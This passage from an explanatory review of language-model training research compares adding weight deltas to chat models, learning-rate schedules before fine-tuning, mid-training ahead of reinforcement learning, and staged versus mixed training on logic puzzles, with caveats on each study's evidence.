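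For both models, the addition trained on the base model gave better results at every checkpoint than the one trained directly on the chat model. At full strength, the latter made the chat model's answers worse than they were without it. This is the clearest direct comparison of the two orders, because the text and method were the same and only the starting model differed.

Even the better addition worked best when Guerra and colleagues weakened it. They multiplied it by a number λ before adding it to the weights:

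W_new = W_chat + λΔW

With λ at 1, the usual setting, Qwen scored 68.8, about the same as the untrained chat model. With λ at 0.3 it scored 71.9. Llama scored 63.2 with λ at 1, below its starting point, and 68.5 with λ at 0.4. The drop with λ at 1 came mainly from precision, the part of the score that falls when an answer contains material that the reference doesn't. A model that has started to go back to writing drilling reports might well add such material, though the score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

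The best scores are probably a little too high, because Guerra and colleagues chose the checkpoint and λ on the same questions they used for the final scores. The questions also came with the relevant passages from the reports, so the test measures how well a model reads such reports more than what it remembers from them. This may be why fine-tuning on questions and answers worked better than any training on documents. Fine-tuning alone gave scores of 75.7 for Qwen and 75.5 for Llama. Adding a small share of the document training raised Llama's score to 76.0 but did not improve Qwen's.

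### How pretraining choices affect later fine-tuning

Developers often choose each stage's settings to get the best model at the end of that stage. This is reasonable only if the best base model also becomes the best model after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives evidence that the best base model often doesn't.

Pretraining normally ends with a low learning rate, because the smaller steps reduce the loss. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights both this way and with a constant rate. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection of instructions, searching for the best fine-tuning rate for each one. The table compares the constant rate with the best result from any schedule that lowered the rate. The first two columns of results describe the model just before fine-tuning.

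| Training before fine-tuning | Loss | Benchmark score | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, pretraining | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B, pretraining | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, pretraining and mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, pretraining and mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, the same and mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

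In all six cases, the constant learning rate gave a worse base model but a better fine-tuned one. The gains after fine-tuning are only about a point, but they are measured against the best of several other schedules. Two of the 8-billion-weight models allow a cleaner comparison. Both had a constant rate in pretraining, but only one had a falling rate in mid-training. The model with the falling rate scored 2.1 points higher before fine-tuning and 2.5 points lower afterwards.

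The researchers explain this by sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. They calculate it as the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Near a minimum, a step of length r in a random direction raises the loss by an average of about

r² × sharpness / 2n

where n is the number of weights. If a model is at a sharp minimum, the changes made in fine-tuning are more likely to damage what it has already learned. Lowering the learning rate left the models at points about two to three times as sharp as the constant rate did.

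The measured scores are better supported than the explanation based on sharpness. Across the schedules tested on the smaller model, sharpness had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after fine-tuning, but with only seven schedules, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Fine-tuning also doesn't move the weights in random directions. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning itself uses small steps, which may give a model pretrained at a constant learning rate some of the benefit of small steps that it missed in pretraining.

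The final base model may not be the best starting point for further training. The researchers recommend that developers release models trained at a constant learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues favoured similar schedules to limit forgetting.

The length of pretraining may matter too. The same researchers cite Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that very long pretraining makes models harder to fine-tune. This fits the result from Marek and colleagues' toy models, in which heavy pretraining made forgetting worse. Sun and Dredze found that the benefit of more pretraining levelled off in OLMo-1B but didn't turn into a loss. A developer with a small budget might therefore do as well with an earlier checkpoint, but these studies don't provide a reliable way to choose one without fine-tuning several.

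The order of the data also mattered when Jiang and colleagues put questions before documents and when Liu and colleagues introduced code early in pretraining.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning depends even more on earlier stages, because it can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using models of 100 million weights and artificial arithmetic problems. They pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, with 15 to 20 operations, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. A small share of mid-training with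 a lot of reinforcement learning worked best on these problems, while more mid-training was better for problems close to those in training. In a separate test, reinforcement learning extended the models' skills to a new kind of story when simple examples of it made up 1% of pretraining, but not when they made up 0.1% or less. The problems were far simpler than real reasoning tasks, so the exact shares are unlikely to apply to large models.

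### Whether separate stages are necessary

All the stages use the same loss formula, so a developer could mix the data from every stage instead of training on it in sequence. Song and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a model with 124 million weights to solve logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, several people live on different floors of a tower, and the model has to work out from a list of clues who lives where.

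Both versions used 20 billion tokens of general text and a 510-million-token collection of worked solutions. In the staged version, the model trained on all the general text, then on the solutions alone, then with reinforcement learning on new puzzles. In the mixed version, Song and colleagues added the solutions to the general text during the last fifth of pretraining. Most of the mixed runs also included some solutions during reinforcement learning.

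Before reinforcement learning, the staged model solved 87% of puzzles that needed only the kinds of reasoning in the worked solutions, compared with 52% for the mixed model that had trained on the most solutions. It also did slightly better on puzzles that combined the steps in new ways, solving 1.9% to the mixed model's 1.3%. But the mixed model did better on larger puzzles. With sixteen attempts at each, it solved 2.3% of them, compared with 0.4% for the staged model.

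After reinforcement learning, the best staged model solved 24.5% of the puzzles with new combinations and 16.9% of the larger ones. The best mixed models beat it on both, and also on puzzles larger than any in training. The differences among the staged runs resemble the results on learning rates. The run with the highest score on new combinations before reinforcement learning, 2.1%, ended at only 12.2%, while the best staged model had started at 1.9%.

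With a medium amount of total computation, staged training gave higher accuracy than mixed training on both kinds of puzzle used in reinforcement learning. Mixed training was more accurate with the largest amounts of computation.

#### What the models retained

Mixing also protected what the model had learned from general text. Before reinforcement learning, the mixed models did about as well as a model trained on no puzzles, both at predicting held-out general text and on five general benchmarks. Even the staged model that forgot least was clearly worse on both measures.

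This doesn't prove that separate stages cause forgetting. When the staged models trained on puzzle solutions, their data included no general text, while the mixed models had at least two tokens of general text for every token of solutions. Replaying even a little general text limits forgetting, so a fairer test would include some when the staged models train on solutions.

A second experiment used a model with 760 million weights and a more realistic mix of web pages, mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Song and colleagues drew up to 5% of the tokens from this mix during reinforcement learning on mathematics. For comparison, they trained a staged model on the mix first and then used reinforcement learning alone. Mathematics scores changed little. The models given the mix during reinforcement learning got better at predicting held-out text of this kind, while the staged model got worse.

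The mixed models' improvement on held-out text came with lower accuracy on programming, which fell further as the share of mixed-in text rose. Stopping the added text halfway through reduced both this loss and the improvement. Song and colleagues then trained all the models with reinforcement learning on programming. The mixed models overtook the staged one on both programming tests, and the model with the 5% share did best. Their earlier training had prepared them better for a new task, though this was not visible in their programming scores before reinforcement learning.

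#### What still has to come first

The mixed runs kept much of the usual order. In the puzzle experiment, about the first four-fifths of pretraining used only general text, and reinforcement learning started only after pretraining had ended. In this form of reinforcement learning, a puzzle contributes nothing to training if all sixteen of the model's attempts are wrong. A model trained only on general text solved none of the test puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no training signal.

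Song and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on conversations, so their results don't show whether developers could mix example replies in throughout training in the same way. They also accept that adapting a finished model to a new task will always take another stage. Most people who adapt a model need that extra stage because they start from weights that somebody else has trained.
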